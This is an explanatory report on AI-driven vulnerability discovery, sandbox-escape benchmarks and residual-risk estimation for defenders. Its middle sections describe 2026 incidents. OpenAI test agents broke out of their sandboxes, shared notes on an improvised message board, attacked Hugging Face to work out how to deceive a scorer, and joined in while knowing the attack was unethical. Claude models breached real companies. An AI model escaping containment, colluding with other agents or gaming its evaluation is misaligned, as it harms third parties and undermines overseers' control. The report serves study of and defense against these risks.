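Records that companies and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8-fold, while those from third parties such as researchers and bounty programs rose only 1.6-fold. In previous years, third-party records had grown faster. Lbath and colleagues take this as a sign that the owners of code have gained the most from AI so far. Owners can see source code that others often cannot, and they can build a search system around their own software, as Mozilla did.

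The vulnerabilities don't seem to have become less serious. The share rated high or critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026. It also rose when Lbath and colleagues compared only the same organizations and types of flaw. Where they could date the code, people reported severe bugs at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025. But outside the Linux kernel, the researchers could date only 2% to 3% of the records.

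These old bugs complicate the argument that mature code eventually runs out of vulnerabilities. OpenBSD's vulnerabilities did become rarer over years of human review. In the code that Lbath and colleagues could date, AI-assisted searchers show no sign yet of running out of bugs to find, but they have been searching for at most a couple of years. That is too short a time to tell whether the surge in discoveries will continue or decline.

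More people are also finding vulnerabilities. Among the records that name a finder, 70% of the credits in 2026 went to first-time recipients, compared with 51% in 2025. This could lead to more rediscoveries, which were fairly rare when RAND and others measured them in 2017. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites, within six weeks. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug they find with a language model as already public.

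Yet two intervals have hardly changed. One is the time vendors take to fix a flaw. The Zero Day Initiative, a program that passes researchers' reports to vendors, publishes the date of each report and each fix. In a sample of 1,417 of its cases, the median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median for the most recent quarter was higher, at 148 days, but it is based on only 28 fixed cases.

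The other is the time between disclosure and attack. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. For those it listed within 90 days of disclosure, the median delay was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. The security company Mandiant, which measures the time from a fix to the first known attack, found that it fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. But that was before language models were finding vulnerabilities in real software.

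Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations. Defenders may have handled more findings without slowing down, or attackers may not yet be using these systems on a large scale. The records aren't enough to tell which is correct. They also leave out attacks that nobody has noticed, so the evidence that attackers have not become faster is weaker than the evidence that more people are finding bugs.

### More passes against better models

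Many things changed at once in these audits, so controlled tests are better at separating the effects of search volume and search quality. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested how many known vulnerabilities a model finds when it searches the same code repeatedly. The researchers work at AISLE, a security company, and used 95 vulnerabilities that the company's AI tool had discovered in eight projects, including curl and OpenSSL.

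Ten cheaper models each made four passes over every vulnerable piece of code. A pass counted as a success only if the model identified the right code, the cause of the flaw, how an attacker could trigger it and what would happen. Another language model judged the answers.

Four passes found about 12 to 20 more vulnerabilities per model than one pass. On average, a single pass found 68% of what the same model found in four. Of the vulnerabilities that a model found at all, it missed 62% in at least one of the four passes. A model that misses a flaw on its first pass may therefore find it on the next, without a better model or better instructions.

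But repeating passes did not make up for large differences between models. The best model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 vulnerabilities in four passes. The extra three passes added at most about 20, so one pass would have found roughly 45 or more. The weakest model, Mistral Small 4, found only 38 in its best set of four passes.

Different models miss different vulnerabilities, as different bounty hunters do, and mixing models helped slightly more than repeating the same one. One pass by each of the four best models found 68 vulnerabilities on average, compared with 65 for four passes by GPT-5.6 luna. This small gain could be partly chance. Mixing also saved money. Twelve passes by three inexpensive models found 70 vulnerabilities for $66, while GPT-5.6 luna's four passes cost $128.

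Each model made four passes with a short security briefing about the code and four without. These 80 passes found 85 of the 95 vulnerabilities. With the briefing, no model found 11 of the 95, and nine of those 11 were in programs written in C. The typical model found 81% of the vulnerabilities in JavaScript code but only 31% of those in C, the main language of operating system kernels. AISLE's tool had found all 95, so a better method found a few flaws that dozens of passes by weaker searchers missed. The benchmark can't include vulnerabilities that AISLE's tool missed, so it probably understates how hard the remaining ones are to find.

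In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) studied how much the results of identical searches vary. The security company Snyk ran 300 scans of ten small JavaScript projects. Five configurations of Claude models each scanned every project five times, for a total of 250 scans. The other 50 used Snyk's own conventional scanner, which gives the same result every time and served as the standard for comparison.

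Of the 158 model findings that Snyk's scanner also reported, 134 appeared in all five runs. The models also reported 161 distinct problems that the scanner did not, of which 80 appeared in only one run and 22 in all five.

Not all of these 161 reports described real vulnerabilities. In one project, every model run reported that an attacker could insert commands into a database query, but the function only printed the query and never contacted a database. In another project, every run reported a similar flaw that was probably real and that Snyk's scanner had missed. The number of runs that report a flaw therefore doesn't establish whether it is real. Repeated scans can add reports without finding more vulnerabilities, so somebody has to check each report.

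More spending did not reliably improve the results. Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting cost 5.7 times as much per session as Opus 4.6 at a medium setting. It found slightly more of the scanner's vulnerabilities, 71% against 68%, but a much larger share of its reports had no match in the scanner's results. The test measures agreement with Snyk's commercial scanner on projects that are tiny compared with a browser or a kernel.

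A third test avoids false alarms by counting only actual crashes. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, 2026) gave three Claude models 77 tasks based on confirmed bugs in open-source projects. The models could read the code and try inputs but couldn't fuzz the test program, because the researchers wanted to measure how well the models understood the code rather than how long they could fuzz it. Any distinct crash counted, including one from an unreported bug.

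Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest of the three models, caused a crash in 60 tasks, including 12 where neither of the others did. It failed in four tasks where the weaker Sonnet 4.6 succeeded, and all three models failed in 13. Sonnet 4.6 also found more distinct crashes than Opus 4.8 in several tasks that both solved. Given how much repeated passes varied in HoF-Bench, luck may explain some of the differences in both directions.

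### AISLE's claim about small models

AISLE has disputed that finding such vulnerabilities requires a model as strong as Mythos Preview. In an earlier test, it gave small open models several vulnerabilities that developers of leading models had used to advertise their systems. The small models reproduced much of the published analysis, and their ranking varied between vulnerabilities.

But AISLE's testers had first isolated the relevant code, as Simecek and colleagues acknowledge. The models only had to recognize a flaw in a short passage, and they might miss the same flaw if they had to search a large program for it.

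HoF-Bench gives models less help, but still a lot. Each task names one to seven files to examine, always including the main vulnerable one, and these typically total about 900 lines. The models can also look up related code elsewhere in the project. The results show that inexpensive models can recognize many real vulnerabilities when told which files to examine, but not that they could search a whole project on their own.

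AISLE's supporters could reply that the search system can take over this part of the work. Even with Mythos Preview, Mozilla also assigned each virtual machine a specific file. A cheap model could in principle go through every file in turn and eventually start in the right place.

The difficulty would then be false alarms. In HoF-Bench, models produced about four separate reports for each known vulnerability they found, although every task included a file with a real flaw. If only one file in a thousand had a vulnerability and the model made two wrong reports per file, engineers would have to check about 2,000 wrong reports for each real vulnerability. A search system can reduce this burden by requiring a working test for each finding, as Mozilla's does, but the model must then be able to write the test.

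Open models can already report vulnerabilities accurately in a good system. Lbath and colleagues cite an audit from October 2026 in which 94.5% of the reports from DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model, were true. That model is much larger than the ones in AISLE's first test, and the figure doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities it missed. AISLE's results therefore support the narrower claim that a good search system lets cheaper models find many of the same bugs. No one has tested whether they would have found most of the 271 in Firefox.

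## Sandbox escape in controlled tests and in real incidents

The AI audits of Firefox and other software tested how well models find flaws in code they are given. A model trying to escape a sandbox must instead find a way out, often without seeing the source code of the software that confines it. Marchand and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, measured how often language models succeed. In 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic also escaped from test environments that their developers had meant to be closed.

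### SandboxEscapeBench

Marchand and colleagues call their test SandboxEscapeBench. It has 18 tasks, each with a container in which the testers have planted a weakness. The container runs inside a virtual machine, so a model that escapes from the container is still confined. A test run works as follows:

1. The testers put a file with a secret text in the virtual machine, outside the container.
2. They give the model a command line inside the container and tell it to escape and find the text. They don't tell it which weakness to use.
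3. The model types commands and reads the results until it submits the right text, gives up or runs out of tokens.
4. The run counts as an escape only if the submitted text matches exactly.

The exact match guards against false claims, which some models make often. DeepSeek-R1 submitted an average of 21 wrong texts per run.

All the weaknesses are publicly known. Some are misconfigurations, such as write access to the host's files. Others are bugs in the Linux kernel or in the software that starts and manages containers. A security expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a professional would need, from less than ten minutes to one or two hours. Two other experts gave similar ratings.

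Each model made five runs per task, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with these results:

| Difficulty | Tasks | Planted weaknesses | Runs in which GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 6 | Wrong settings | Nearly all |
| 3 | 7 | Known flaws and wrong settings that take more skill to exploit | 40% |
| 4 and 5 | 5 | Complex known flaws | None |

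Overall, both models escaped in about half of their runs. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, escaped in 18%, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B in 16%.

A model that scored zero on one of the hardest tasks may still be able to solve it. If it had a one in three chance of success on each run, it would fail all five runs about 13% of the time.

Newer models did not always escape more often. GPT-5.2 escaped in 27% of its runs, compared with 50% for its predecessor, GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills, but it also tried less. In a sample of one run per task, GPT-5.2 at first refused four of the 18 tasks. It also stopped before using up its budget in 92% of the runs it failed, while Opus 4.5 never stopped early. A low escape rate can therefore result from too little searching rather than an inability to find the vulnerability.

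### Larger budgets and a stronger model

Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Böhme and Falk found the same pattern when they doubled the number of fuzzing machines. Marchand and colleagues point out that the token-budget trend is an average over many weaknesses, and that success on any one of them need not rise so smoothly. A model might fail at a task with every budget up to a million tokens and then solve it with two million. Many runs cost only about a dollar, so an attacker could afford a large number.

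Shortly after releasing the benchmark, the researchers tested four newer models with 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the earlier budget. Claude Mythos Preview escaped at least once in every task, including the five hardest, which GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 had never solved.

This result combines a stronger model with a larger budget, and it uses a more lenient measure, under which a task counts as solved if at least one of five runs escapes. Comparing Mythos Preview with the other three models is fairer, because all four had the same token budget. Mythos Preview failed 14 times, GPT-5.4 Pro 30 times, Claude Opus 4.6 31 times and GPT-5.5 32 times. If each model made 90 runs, Mythos Preview escaped in 84% of them and the other three in 64% to 67%. A better model therefore made a clear difference even without extra tokens, although a token may take more computation in one model than in another.

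On the hard tasks, the newer models' success eventually stopped rising with the token budget. Many of the failed runs ended because the model's own exploit had crashed the sandbox. Crashes accounted for about half of GPT-5.5's failures, nearly two thirds of those of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, and all 14 of Mythos Preview's. They typically came early, at a median of 11% of the way through the record of the run. After a crash the model could no longer issue commands, so a larger budget couldn't help. We therefore can't tell whether the models had reached the limit of their ability or would have done better with more tokens in a sandbox that didn't crash.

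Marchand and colleagues still count crashes as failures, because in practice a crash would probably alert the operators and end the attempt. A fuzzer can crash its target thousands of times and restart it, but an AI agent that crashes its own sandbox may not get another try.

### Hints and unplanned routes

Marchand and colleagues gave GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 a hint that revealed the planted weakness, to separate finding a weakness from exploiting it. The hint helped both models a lot with budgets under 100,000 tokens, so finding the weakness seems to be the main obstacle early on. With larger budgets, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5.

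The researchers suspect that GPT-5 learns useful things while exploring, and that the hint cut its exploration short. Another possibility is that GPT-5 could find most of the weaknesses by itself if it had enough tokens, but failed because it couldn't turn them into a working exploit.

During development, the testers also found that models had escaped in four unplanned ways. One model guessed a default password for the virtual machine, and another used a default key that anyone can find online. In the other two cases, models used known flaws in old versions of the kernel instead of the planted ones. Opus 4.5 did this in one case even though it had access to a ready-made exploit for the planted flaw.

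The testers closed all four routes. They had overlooked them in an environment they had built to study escapes, even though none was an unknown vulnerability. A defender's list of holes can therefore be incomplete even if it only needs to cover public flaws.

The benchmark doesn't measure how well models find unknown vulnerabilities. Published descriptions exist for the planted weaknesses, along with exploit code in many cases, and a model may remember this material from training because some of it is about a decade old. Marchand and colleagues left out unknown vulnerabilities because a fixed set of known ones makes results easier to compare. They also excluded escapes from the virtual machine itself.

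Every container in the benchmark was built with a weakness, so the results also don't show how many weaknesses there are in a container that is fully up to date and correctly configured. Mythos Preview's success means that operators shouldn't rely on a container with a known weakness, but not that the model can escape from every container.

### Token budgets in other hacking tests

Other tests from AISI provide more evidence on the effect of the budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, studied how the computing effort that a model may use during a test affects its score. They used seven benchmarks and up to 12 models. Two of the benchmarks are about hacking:

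- A set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden text. The limit is 50 million tokens per attempt.
- The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a computer network. It has 32 steps, and the limit is 100 million tokens per attempt.

Larger budgets substantially improved results in cybersecurity, as they did in mathematics and some other fields. Newer models usually did better with large budgets, which let them solve harder tasks more reliably. A test with a small budget can therefore underestimate what a model can do, and the error may grow as models improve. The newest model was also the strongest in the network tests, where a version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks from beginning to end.

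McFadyen and colleagues also compared spending a budget on one long attempt with spending it on several short ones. Several short attempts helped most on question-answering tasks and least when the model worked in an environment that changes as it works, such as a computer on which it can create files and run programs. A sandbox is such an environment, so a model trying to escape may do better with one long attempt than with ten short ones. If so, the number of attempts alone would be a poor measure of how hard it has searched.

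In both hacking tests, the models attack systems that the testers set up as targets and don't have to get out of their own environment, so neither test measures sandbox escape. The skills overlap, but a model's score on a simulated network can't be converted into a chance of escaping from a container.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI described the incident in its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August. On the same day, METR, which evaluates AI models, published its own account of how the agents behaved.

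The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to exploit a given vulnerability in a target program. They ran in containers without direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted on its own network. Many agents shared this service, and it could contact places that they were not supposed to reach.

The first signs of trouble came during training. On May 8, an agent received a task that depended on online files it couldn't open. It tried to get them through the package service and failed. On May 26, other agents reached the internet through a vulnerability in the service.

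By then, agents had also begun to leave one another notes in the package service. They didn't need a vulnerability for this, because OpenAI had given them a shared account that could write files there. A fuzzer would not have detected this gap in the isolation between agents, because every part of the service was working as its developers intended.

On June 26, agents used a previously unknown vulnerability to gain administrator rights over the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs before the breach. On July 4, the agents' heavy use made the service unavailable, which led the company to investigate.

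OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the vulnerable functions and removed the shared account from new tests. It resumed its hacking tests on July 7. Just after midnight on July 8, agents were on the internet again. According to OpenAI, the agents had found another previously unknown vulnerability in the same service.

The speed of this second discovery suggests that fixing one hole achieves little if another is easy to find. But most of the agents ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier holes were open. OpenAI found that this training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploring and exploiting their environment, which probably made them better at finding similar holes, or at least more inclined to look.

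On July 9, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. OpenAI doesn't identify the flaw that allowed this. One of the agents then tried to access the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it until it found a way around them through the package service. The system was layered so that an agent would need more than one flaw to get out, and this agent found all the flaws it needed in one night.

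Once online, the agents collected passwords and access keys that people had accidentally made public. They combined these with vulnerabilities in Hugging Face's systems. Between July 11 and July 13, they ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories.

Another escape took place inside OpenAI's network on July 19. Agents noticed that a machine was running a version of the Linux kernel with a recently published flaw. They adapted an existing exploit to get from a container to its host. SandboxEscapeBench tests this kind of escape, and a timely update would have prevented it.

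### Searching as a group

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on July 7 to July 13, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found the improvised message board in the package service, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents were trying to pass their test, not to escape the sandbox for its own sake. Many of them had impossible tasks, because nobody can exploit the given vulnerability in the way the task requires. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These are 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

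Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the secret texts they were supposed to capture, but they believed an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained them. According to METR, OpenAI wasn't using such a check, so the agents could have submitted the texts and received full marks. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

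This resembles the sorting example, in which an evolutionary algorithm used a hole only because it improved the score. Unlike the algorithm, the agents could reason about what they were doing. METR found that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would help the group.

Working as a group made the agents' search more powerful. When one agent discovered how to read files from Hugging Face's servers, another repeated the attack and posted it on the message board, and hundreds of agents then changed their plans to take part. Böhme and Falk similarly found that fuzzers discovered much more when they shared useful inputs.

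Some agents also carried out experiments likely to ruin their own runs, so that others could learn from the result. A single agent can't risk many such experiments because a crash may end its search, but a group can continue as long as one of its agents reports what happened.

METR believes the group achieved things that even a long-running agent with similar abilities probably could not have achieved alone, but it would need further experiments to be sure. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on AI agents to read most of them and expect that some errors remain.

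### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to examine its own hacking tests. On July 30, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organizations. The network isolation around a test environment run by an outside company had failed. bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026) attributes the failure to a "configuration error" that left the models with access to the open internet.

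The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Each had to retrieve a secret text from another machine, in a scenario its instructions presented as fictional. The models did not need an unknown vulnerability to leave the test environment, and according to PBS they entered the organizations' systems with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. The three models behaved differently when they came across evidence that their targets were real (Paganini, 2026, *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*).

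The earliest of these incidents took place in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic had identified all three by July 24, only a day after it began reviewing its transcripts.

The table lists the main failures at both companies.

| Company and date | Boundary that failed | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from April | Block on internet access | Wrong setting |
| OpenAI, from May | Separation between agents | Shared account that let agents leave files |
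| OpenAI, June 26 | Access rights in the package service | Unknown vulnerability |
| OpenAI, from July 8 | Block on internet access | Another unknown vulnerability in the same service |
| OpenAI, July 19 | Container on an internal machine | Publicly known kernel flaw |

The unknown vulnerabilities are the most important evidence that stronger search finds more holes. They show that current models can find new flaws in working software meant to confine them, which tests with planted weaknesses cannot show. The wrong setting at Anthropic is weaker evidence, because a model needs little searching to use an internet connection that is already open.

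### Whether the incidents show an effect of search power

To measure the effect of search power, we need to know how often weaker and stronger searches lead to an escape. That requires a count of the runs without an escape, and the available counts are incomplete.

The best figure comes from Anthropic. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found that six of them, or about one in 23,500, were involved in the three incidents. This figure mostly reflects how often a model with a possible route to the internet ended up in somebody else's system. It doesn't measure how much searching it takes to find a route. Measuring that would require grouping the runs by model and token budget, and comparing sandboxes in which the models had to find the route themselves.

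The count for OpenAI is much rougher. If at least 10,000 agents took part, the 1,200 on the message board were no more than 12% of them, and the true share is probably far lower. METR could not publish the exact number because OpenAI had it removed from the report. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran the internal research model and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol, but we can't tell which model was more likely to escape without knowing how many agents OpenAI launched with each model.

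Counting agents also overstates the number of discoveries, because a few agents found the holes and hundreds of others learned about them from the message board. We therefore learn little from the count about how hard the holes were to find.

Some of OpenAI's data do suggest that search volume has an effect. Agents were more likely to probe their sandbox and join the message board if they could work for longer. Attempts to probe the environment also became more frequent during one of the research model's training runs.

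Both results have other explanations. An agent that runs longer has more time to find notes left by others, even if it is no better at finding holes. Training may also have made the model more willing to break rules without making it more capable. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its previous level when they had the instructions and supporting software of its coding product, Codex. New instructions are unlikely to make a model a hundred times worse at finding vulnerabilities, so most of this drop probably comes from a change in what the agents try to do.

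The known incidents are also a biased sample. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI reported a breach, and other companies may have had escapes that nobody has looked for. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents of misbehavior by AI agents across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log such cases systematically. To measure search power, the logs would also have to include runs without incidents and record the model, token budget and sandbox version for every run.

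## Whether a defender can find every hole first

An AI company can search its own sandbox for holes before it puts a capable model inside. At some point the search stops finding new ones, and the company has to decide how strongly that suggests that none remain.

### What a search that finds nothing proves

Suppose a fuzzer tries a million random inputs and none causes an error. If each input had a 3 in a million chance of triggering a bug, the fuzzer would get this far without an error only about 5% of the time, so the true chance is probably lower. But the program could easily contain a bug that each input has a 1 in 100 million chance of triggering. The fuzzer would miss such a bug 99% of the time, and an attacker who tried a billion inputs would almost certainly find it.

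*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) cites Hamlet and Taylor's argument that failing to find a vulnerability, no matter how much one tests, does not justify any confidence that a program has none. Böhme proposes the more modest goal of estimating the residual risk, which is the probability that the next attempt reveals a vulnerability the search has not yet found.

Residual risk, the chance that the next attempt reveals a new bug, is usually estimated with the Good-Turing estimator, which divides the number of bugs seen exactly once by the number of attempts. If a fuzzer makes 1,000 attempts and hits one bug 40 times, another 7 times, and two more once each, the estimated residual risk is 2 in 1,000, or 0.2%. This works because, if the 1,000 attempts were shuffled, the last one would reveal a new bug only if it hit a bug that no other attempt hit. Two of the 1,000 attempts did so.

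Many bugs can remain even when the residual risk is low. In the earlier example, a program has eight bugs, whose chances of being found per attempt range from 10⁻² down to 10⁻⁹. After 100,000 attempts, the residual risk is only about 1 in 200,000, but on average more than four of the eight bugs remain.

The formula relies on bugs seen exactly once, so it gives a risk of zero when a fuzzer has found no bugs. Böhme avoids this by counting every new behavior, such as a path through the program that no earlier input took. He treats a new bug as one kind of new behavior, so the chance of any new behavior is an upper limit on the residual risk. The statistics come from ecology, where researchers use a sample of animals to estimate how many species live in a forest. Böhme tested the method on six programs over a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing, and the estimates became more accurate the longer the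 fuzzer ran.

In his example, a client wants the risk to be at most 1 in 100 million per attempt. OSS-Fuzz was then generating about 10 trillion inputs a day for some 50 projects, or about 200 billion per project. At that rate, a bug with a 1 in 100 million chance per input would turn up in less than a minute on average. A risk per attempt therefore means little without the number of attempts an attacker can make.

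The upper limit can also be much too high. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes a program whose hundredth input reaches a large region of new code. The number of pieces of code seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the formula gives a probability of 10.21, although a probability can't exceed 1. The paper's improved version counts the inputs that reached such code, which gives 3 in 100. On eight real programs, its typical error was about a fifth of the original's. On four programs with bugs that random fuzzing could find, even the improved estimate was tens to hundreds of times too high. Overestimates waste testing time but don't make a program look safer than it is.

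### Fuzzers that improve as they search

These estimates assume that the chance of hitting each bug stays the same throughout the search, but with a coverage-guided fuzzer it changes. In the earlier example of a program that crashes on the input "bad!", a fuzzer that changes one character at a time starts with practically no chance of causing a crash. Once it has found the first three characters, its chance rises to about 1 in 4,096 per attempt.

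In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimators designed for random fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk when the fuzzer learns from coverage, a problem they call adaptive bias. An engineer who trusts these estimators may stop a search that would have to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the desired level of risk.

Correcting for this is difficult. One correction keeps separate counts for each input in the fuzzer's collection and averages them according to how often the fuzzer picks each input. Lee and Böhme tested it in 24-hour runs on eight programs, where it typically overestimated the chance of reaching new code by a factor of about 70. Their refinement reduced that factor to about 33. Another existing correction underestimated this chance on every program, typically by a factor of about 2,600. A defender with a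 good fuzzer can get a cautious upper limit on the chance of reaching new code, but not a precise figure.

### Different odds for a different searcher

Even a perfect estimate of residual risk would apply only to the searcher that produced the data. Böhme limits his method to the fuzzer's own search space, so a bug that the fuzzer can't reach adds nothing to the estimate, however easily someone else might find it.

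In the eight-bug program, a better method raised one bug's chance of being found from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ per attempt and left the others unchanged. After 100,000 attempts with the old method, its residual risk, the chance that the next attempt reveals a new bug, is about 1 in 200,000. For a searcher who then starts using the better method, that chance is about 1 in 10,000, or roughly 22 times as high. The old method's records do not show this increase.

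A project at Arizona State University shows how much the search method can matter. WeLiveSecurity (2026), a security company's blog, reports on a talk by Yan Shoshitaishvili, whose team wanted to match the 479 Linux kernel vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview had reportedly found. The team found about 300 flaws with older GPT models, about 600 after giving the models a workflow similar to that of Mythos, and about 1,000 after training them on the properties of known vulnerabilities. Some of the increase may come from more searching, but an estimate of residual risk based on the first 300 would not have accounted for what the later methods could find.

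A defender should therefore test an AI agent's sandbox with a searcher as similar to that agent as possible. A year of fuzzing without a crash is weak evidence that the sandbox can contain an agent that reads documentation, tries passwords and combines several small flaws.

### What undecidability implies for a finite program

In *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, Spring (2023) argues that vulnerabilities are effectively unlimited. He starts from two results in computing theory. Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. Rice's theorem extends this to every nontrivial property of what programs do, including whether they ever break a given security rule.

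Spring argues by contradiction that no procedure can label every state of every program as secure or insecure. Such a procedure would have to determine which states each program can reach, and so whether the program ever stops. No procedure can determine that for all programs.

Undecidability rules out a procedure that works for all programs, but a defender needs only one that works for a particular sandbox. Some programs are easy to check completely, such as one that prints a single word and stops. Nor does undecidability imply that any given program has infinitely many vulnerabilities. If a program fails to check the length of a name, infinitely many overlong names may trigger the error, but one added check fixes them all. If we count vulnerabilities by the repairs they need, a program of fixed length has a finite number.

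Spring accepts that an isolated computer with 4 GB of memory has a finite number of states, but objects that in practice nobody could check them all. A program that can use 3.5 GB has about 10 to the power of 8.4 billion possible states, whereas cryptographers consider 10⁷⁷ possibilities too many to search. He adds that a network connection lets a program read and write without limit, so an infinite machine is the better model. However, the program's own memory remains finite however much data it reads and writes.

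There are too many states to check one by one, but program verification can cover many at once with a mathematical proof. In Spring's example, a single statement about a loop can replace the 2⁸¹⁹² possible contents of a small block of memory. He doubts that such proofs can cover a whole modern system, and they can't correct a faulty design. This is a serious practical obstacle, though it depends on the system's size and design.

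His point about security rules is harder to avoid. Whether something is a vulnerability depends on what the system's owner wants to prevent. When that changes, a defender may have a new hole even if the code stays the same. For example, the shared account that let OpenAI's agents leave one another notes was convenient, and it became a vulnerability only when somebody wanted to keep the agents apart.

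Spring also rejects estimating the number of remaining vulnerabilities by comparing two samples, as ecologists do to count fish, because two fuzzing runs aren't independent and it is often unclear whether two crashes have the same cause. Böhme's method partly avoids these problems, because it needs only one series of attempts and can count paths instead of crashes. But it estimates the chance of finding something on the next attempt, so it doesn't refute Spring's claim that there is always more to find.

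### The race between defender and attacker

Even if the vulnerabilities are finite, the defender has to find the ones that matter before an attacker does. Suppose a defender makes 100,000 attempts on the eight-bug program and fixes everything it finds, about 3.7 bugs on average. An attacker then searches the repaired program. The attacker gets a particular bug only if the defender missed it and the attacker hits it. With *N* attempts by the defender and *m* by the attacker, the expected number of such bugs is

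Σᵢ (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*N* [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*m*].

The attacker uses the defender's method in the first three columns of the table and the better method described above in the last column.

| Attacker's attempts | Bugs expected | Chance of at least one | Bugs expected with the better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.5% | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.045 | 4.5% | 0.68 |
| 100,000 | 0.33 | 31% | 1.3 |
| 1 million | 1.0 | 76% | 2.0 |
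| 10 million | 2.0 | 98% | 2.9 |

If the defender and attacker put in equal effort, the attacker still has a 31% chance of finding a bug that the defender missed, because both search at random. The defender has to make about ten times as many attempts as the attacker to reduce that chance to 4.5%.

In this example, the number of bugs the attacker can expect to find depends on the ratio of the attacker's effort to the defender's. Each tenfold increase in attempts yields about one more bug, so the attacker can expect roughly log₁₀(1 + *m*/*N*) bugs. If both sides become a hundred times faster, that number hardly changes, at least until few bugs are left.

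In a larger example from Böhme and Falk, Google runs its fuzzers on 25,000 machines for a month and finds nothing new. It then uses 2.5 million machines for another month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. They say an attacker with 5 million machines would have at most about a 15% chance of finding another critical bug within a month, and an attacker with 250 million machines would find at most five.

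The second figure follows from their law, because going from 2.5 million machines to 250 million is another hundredfold increase. The first figure, 15%, doesn't seem to follow, because five bugs per hundredfold increase is about 0.75 bugs per doubling, so twice as many machines should give much better odds. It would fit if a hundredfold increase yielded only one bug. Even so, the defender's position in this example is strong, since hardly any attacker could assemble 250 million machines.

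In the last column of the table, an attacker with the better method and a tenth of the defender's attempts can expect to find 0.68 bugs, twice as many as an attacker with the old method and as many attempts as the defender. Almost all of this comes from the one bug that the better method makes easy to find. To have a 95% chance of finding that bug with the old method, the defender would have needed 300 million attempts, 3,000 times as many as it made. If the defender had used the better method first, 100,000 attempts would almost certainly have removed the bug, and the attacker's expected number of bugs would have returned to 0.33.

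### Mozilla's claim that defenders can find every bug

Mozilla's optimism is based on a similar comparison of methods. It writes that for years neither the software industry nor attackers were winning. Companies thought it unrealistic to eliminate every exploit, so they tried to make exploits too expensive for most attackers to afford. Automated tools found some bugs cheaply, but others took a skilled person months to find. An attacker could spend those months on a single bug, while the defender had to protect the whole browser.

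Mozilla believes that AI closes this gap. It found no category or complexity of vulnerability that people can find but Claude Mythos Preview can't. If AI makes every vulnerability easy to find, attackers no longer gain an advantage by spending months of expert work on the search. Mozilla also doesn't expect future models to find vulnerabilities that people can't understand, because people designed Firefox in modules they could understand. It therefore claims that the number of defects is finite and that defenders can now find them all.

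In terms of the table, AI moves the defender from the old method to the better one. This is a good reason to expect defenders to do better than before, but it doesn't show that they will find everything. A model may be able to find bugs of every category and still miss many in each. In repeated tests on known vulnerabilities, models often missed bugs on one pass that they found on another. Outside researchers also continued to report new sandbox escapes in Firefox after Mozilla's large search in the spring of 2026.

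Readers debated the claim about future models in the comments on LWN's *Firefox* (2026), a post on a Linux news site. One, rgmoore, wrote that if models level off near the ability of the best human researchers, today's leading tools will be cheap within a year or two, and every project will be able to use them. If models surpass those researchers, rgmoore wrote, defenders will have to rely on tools that find bugs people can't understand. Another reader, cypherpunks2, replied that a bug no person would have found can still make sense once a model points it out.

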